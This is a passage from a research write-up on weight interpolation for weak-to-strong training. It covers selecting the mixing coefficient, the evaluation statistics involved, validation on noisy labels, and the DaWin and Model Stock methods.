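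Changes in confidence can also look like recovery. A mixture may have a lower loss than the weak-label model only because it is less confident in its wrong answers. Temperature scaling, which divides all of the weak-label model's scores by one number, can make that model less confident without changing any answer. If this lowers the loss as much as mixing does, the base model contributed no knowledge. Accuracy needs a different adjustment, because a supervisor that labels too many answers "incorrect" may train the student to do the same. Adding a constant to the student's score for "correct" would fix some of those errors without the base model. Researchers should fit the temperature and the constant on the data reserved for choosing α, then check whether mixing still improves on the adjusted weak-label model.

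The path from the base model to a model trained on true labels shows gains unrelated to label errors, such as those from undoing forgetting. If that path peaks 1 point above its better endpoint and the weak-label path peaks 2 points above its own, label errors account for about 1 point of the second gain. This subtraction is rough because the model trained on true labels is more accurate, so interpolation has less room to improve on it.

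The path to the model trained on random errors helps distinguish memorized mistakes from learned patterns. If accuracy peaked partway along this path but not along the weak-label path, that would mean interpolation removes noise but leaves the supervisor's systematic errors in place. If random errors don't reduce accuracy, which can happen in a short training run, this path can't show whether interpolation removes their effect.

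### How many test items it takes

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test questions as a random sample from a larger population of possible questions. The standard error of an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ independent questions is then

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For 80% accuracy on 2,000 items, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 2,000), or about 0.9 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from about 78.2% to 81.8%.

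Comparing two mixtures as if they had taken separate tests would give a standard error of about 1.3 points for the difference. But they answer the same questions, and most of their answers match. For each item, subtract one mixture's score from the other's. The result is 0 when both are right or both are wrong, and 1 or −1 when only one is right. If that happens on 8% of items and the difference in accuracy is small,

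$$\text{SE}_{\text{difference}}\approx\sqrt{\frac{0.08}{2{,}000}}\approx 0.6\text{ points}.$$

A gain must be at least about 1.2 points to be statistically significant at the 5% level. An 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 1 point requires about 6,300 test items.

These figures assume that the questions are independent. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was about three times the one that assumes independence. The figures also account only for uncertainty from the choice of test items. Fine-tuning again with another seed gives a different model, so the experiment repeats each run.

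#### The best of eleven

Suppose all eleven mixtures have the same true accuracy and any two of them differ in correctness on 8% of the 2,000 items. Some will score above their true accuracy by luck and some below, and the highest score will be about 0.7 points too high on average. A researcher who reports that score will usually find a gain over the weak-label model where none exists. Neighbouring mixtures differ on fewer items, which makes the overestimate somewhat smaller.

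*ZooClaw-FashionSigLIP2* (2026), which interpolates a model for searching fashion images, selects α from ten values on its evaluation benchmarks and argues that the risk of overfitting is minimal because α is a single number. This argument is reasonable when the gain or the benchmark is large. Wortsman and colleagues also chose their best α on the test results they reported, but ImageNet has 50,000 test images. With the same 8% disagreement, the score of the best of their 21 mixtures would be less than 0.2 points too high, so most of the 0.9-point gain for the larger CLIP model would remain. On 2,000 items, choosing α this way could produce most of a 1-point gain.

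Choosing α on one set of items and measuring the gain on another gives an unbiased estimate of the chosen mixture's gain, because luck in the first set does not carry over to the second. If data are scarce, a researcher can split the items in half, choose α on each half, measure the gain on the other half, and average the two results.

Testing every mixture against every other creates a similar problem. Eleven mixtures make 55 pairs, and if all were equally good, about three pairs would differ "significantly" at the 5% level by chance. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends Miller's paired tests to this case by fitting one statistical model to all the scores. A simpler plan is to choose one mixture using the selection items and compare it only with the two ends of the path.

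### Why weak labels choose the wrong mixture

If a developer without true labels holds back some weak labels and picks the mixture that agrees with them most, the choice will favour the end of the path that best imitates the supervisor. This is because correcting a supervisor's error lowers agreement just as losing a correct answer does. In the example, the better mixture corrects 60 supervisor errors and loses 30 correct answers, so it agrees with the supervisor on only 73% of items, compared with 82% for the weak-label model.

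This does not happen with every kind of error. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, proved that a perfect classifier also has the highest possible accuracy on noisy labels, under two assumptions. The chance of a wrong label must depend only on the item's true class, and the correct label must be the most common one within each class. If a two-way task has the same error rate ε for both answers,

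$$\text{agreement}=\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)\times\text{true accuracy}.$$

The mixture with the highest true accuracy then also has the highest expected agreement, but the differences between mixtures are smaller. At ε = 40%, true accuracies of 70% and 73% become agreements of 54.0% and 54.6%. This gap is one-fifth as large, so detecting it takes about 25 times as many items. Chen and colleagues call a small noisy validation set reliable, but their example gives a margin of up to 4.8 points with 1,000 labels, which is too wide to choose between neighbouring mixtures.

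A supervisor that rejects long answers breaks the first assumption, because its errors depend on the answer's length as well as its true class. Such a failure can be detected when a model agrees with new noisy labels more often than those labels are right, which could happen only by chance under the theorem's assumptions. The weak-label model in the example agrees with 82% of labels that are only 60% accurate, so it must be predicting the errors. About a hundred true labels would be enough to notice a gap that large.

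Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues (2021), in *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*, give an example with real networks of noisy validation labels favouring the worse classifier. They made 40% of the labels in an image dataset wrong, with errors that depended on the image, and compared two classifiers trained on it. One had been pretrained on unlabelled images. The other used co-teaching, in which two networks select training examples for each other. The pretrained classifier scored slightly higher on the noisy validation labels (46.5% against 45.9%) but 4.1 points lower on the true ones (65.8% against 69.9%).

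By contrast, *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) reports that noisy validation accuracy was a reliable guide to when to stop training on standard image datasets, including some with uneven error patterns. The two results can both hold if the reliability of noisy validation depends on how well the student can predict the label errors. Weak-to-strong students agree with their supervisors more often than the supervisors are right, so relying on weak-label validation is risky for them, and stopping by weak labels instead of true ones does lower their accuracy.

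The experiment can measure how much accuracy is lost by choosing α with weak labels. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) reports the best test accuracy during training, the average over the last few passes and the accuracy at the point chosen using noisy validation data. For interpolation, the equivalent measurements are accuracy at the best α, at α = 1 and at the α chosen using weak labels.

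### A fixed value or a few trusted labels

Four other ways of choosing α do not rely on agreement with the supervisor. The supporting experiments used image classifiers, and none used labels from a weaker model.

The simplest method is to fix α at 0.5, which Wortsman and colleagues recommend when nothing is known about the task, although ALIGN lost almost 2 points on ImageNet with this setting. A fixed value cannot overfit, but it assumes that the base model is good enough to be weighted equally and that neither model is much more confident than the other. The second assumption fails when the weak-label model has learned a systematic error with near certainty.

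A small set of trusted labels avoids that assumption. With 200 randomly chosen items, the standard error of the difference between two mixtures is about 2 points, which is enough to rule out a disastrous α but not to locate a 1-point peak. Labelling only the items on which the mixtures disagree takes far fewer labels, because the other items cannot affect the comparison. If two mixtures differ on 8% of 2,000 two-way questions, comparing them takes 160 true labels and is as precise as labelling all 2,000. If scores mix linearly, labelling the items on which the base model and the weak-label model disagree, 32% of the items in the example, is enough to compare every mixture on the path.

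Bernhardt and colleagues developed another way to reduce labeling, which ranks items for checking by how improbable the given label is under a trained model, minus the model's overall uncertainty about the item. This puts clear mistakes first and ambiguous items last, and it corrected labels up to four times as efficiently as checking at random. Applied to the weak-label model, it would miss systematic errors. For example, a model that has learned to reject long answers assigns high probability to labels that wrongly reject them. Ranking by the base model's predictions would be safer, unless the base model makes the same errors.

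Trusted labels may also be available only for easy questions. People supervising a model that knows more than they do can verify some of its answers but not the ones that matter most, and the best α for the answers they can verify may be wrong for the others. A developer with several hundred true labels could fine-tune on them directly, so the experiment should include that as a baseline.

### A separate mixture for each input

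DaWin, the method of Oh and colleagues, gives more weight to whichever model is more certain about each input. It measures uncertainty by entropy, $H=-\sum_c p_c\ln p_c$, where $p_c$ is the probability the model gives to answer $c$. Entropy is zero when one answer has all the probability and highest when every answer is equally likely.

1. Rescale each model's confidence by temperature scaling, using labelled validation data.
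2. Run both models on the input and compute the base model's entropy $H_0(x)$ and the fine-tuned model's entropy $H_1(x)$.
3. Set the mixing coefficient for that input to
$$\alpha(x)=\frac{e^{-H_1(x)}}{e^{-H_0(x)}+e^{-H_1(x)}}.$$
4. Adjust the coefficients towards the model with the lower average entropy on the whole test set.
5. Sort the inputs into a few groups with similar coefficients, and build one mixture per group from the group's average. Otherwise every input would need its own network.
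6. Answer each input with its group's mixture.

The table compares DaWin with a single α chosen on labelled ImageNet images.

| CLIP model | ImageNet: fine-tuned | Single α | DaWin | Shifted sets: fine-tuned | Single α | DaWin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 78.4 | 79.1 | 78.7 | 47.1 | 51.0 | 54.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | 82.8 | 83.5 | 83.4 | 56.3 | 64.2 | 66.9 |
| ViT-L/14 | 87.1 | 87.3 | 86.9 | 70.6 | 73.2 | 76.0 |

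DaWin gained about 3 points on the shifted sets and lost up to 0.4 on ImageNet, which is the closer comparison for weak labels. Most of the gain under distribution shift came from using more of the base model rather than from judging each image. For the smallest model, the single α was 0.8. When Oh and colleagues instead drew each image's α at random from a bell curve centred on 0.5, the shifted-set average was already 54.1%. Entropy did help on ImageNet, where the random coefficients scored only 77.5%.

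A better rule for choosing α could raise accuracy further. When the researchers used the true labels to set each image's α, accuracy rose to 83.4% on ImageNet and 60.6% on the shifted sets. Entropy is a limited substitute for those labels. It tracked a model's loss well on images the model got right, but poorly or not at all on those it got wrong. Oh and colleagues proved that the formula in step 3 favours the correct model if that model has the lower entropy. This condition fails when the other model has confidently learned an error.

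Suppose the supervisor rejects a correct long answer, and the weak-label model has learned to reject it with 99% probability, while the base model accepts it with 70% probability. Their entropies are 0.06 and 0.61, so α(x) is 0.64, and DaWin moves towards the weak-label model, which is wrong. If scores mix linearly, only an α below about 0.16 would give the right answer. Step 4 could make this worse, because a weak-label model that is confident on most items would get more weight everywhere.

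On two-way questions, the formula also can't vary α(x) much. Entropy cannot exceed ln 2, so α(x) in step 3 always lies between 1/3 and 2/3. With 1,000 categories, it can come close to 0 or 1. For most weak-to-strong tasks, DaWin without step 4 would therefore differ only modestly from using α = 0.5, while requiring about three times the computation per input.

Calibrating the models without true labels is another obstacle. DaWin's ImageNet accuracy fell from 78.7% to 76.6% without temperature scaling. If a developer calibrated the weak-label model on weak labels, they would fit its confidence to the supervisor's answers, so its confidence in errors it copied from the supervisor would look justified.

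### The angle between two fine-tuned models

Jang, Yun and Han (2024) choose α from the weights alone in *Model Stock*. They fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet 50 times with different random seeds. In every layer, the changes from the base weights had nearly the same length, and the angle between any two changes was nearly constant. The models were almost equally far from a common centre, and averages nearer the centre were more accurate. A single model scored 79.7% on ImageNet, and the average of all 50 scored 80.6%.

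Two fine-tuned models are enough to estimate how far to go. In each layer, treat a model's change from the base weights as a shared part with squared length $M$ plus a random part with squared length $S$. Assume that the shared part and both random parts are at right angles to one another. The angle θ between the two changes then satisfies

$$\cos\theta=\frac{M}{M+S}.$$

Averaging the two models keeps the shared part and halves the squared length of the random part. If we scale this average change by $t$, its squared distance from the centre is $(1-t)^2M+t^2S/2$, which is smallest at

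$$t=\frac{M}{M+S/2}=\frac{2\cos\theta}{1+\cos\theta}.$$

Model Stock mixes the averaged fine-tuned weights and the base weights in proportions $t$ and $1-t$. For two fine-tuned models at an angle of 60°, $t$ is 2/3. For $N$ models, the same reasoning gives $t=N\cos\theta/(1+(N-1)\cos\theta)$. With $N=1$, $t$ is $\cos\theta$, which gives the point closest to the centre on the path from the base model to the one fine-tuned model. Measuring the angle still requires a second fine-tuned model.

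Jang and colleagues tested how much the base model adds after training, beyond averaging the fine-tuned models.

| Fine-tuned models | ImageNet: plain average | With base model | Shifted sets: plain average | With base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.2 | 80.3 | 47.8 | 50.4 |
| 3 | 80.4 | 80.4 | 48.2 | 50.2 |
| 4 | 80.5 | 80.5 | 48.5 | 49.8 |

The base model clearly helped on the shifted sets but added at most 0.1 points on ImageNet. The full version of Model Stock mixes the models after every pass through the data and continues training from the result, so it does not choose α for a finished model.

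With weak labels, the formula can preserve errors that both models learn. If the supervisor wrongly rejects long answers, both models learn to reject them, and this error becomes part of the centre that the formula is meant to approximate. The more consistently they learn it, the smaller the angle and the closer $t$ is to 1. Random label errors may not cancel either, since both models see the same wrong labels, and Mozafari and colleagues found that even unrelated sets of random errors moved the weights in similar directions.

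Training the two models on labels from different supervisors might work better. An error that only one supervisor makes would tend to widen the angle, so the formula would give the base model more weight, but an error that both make would still count as shared knowledge.
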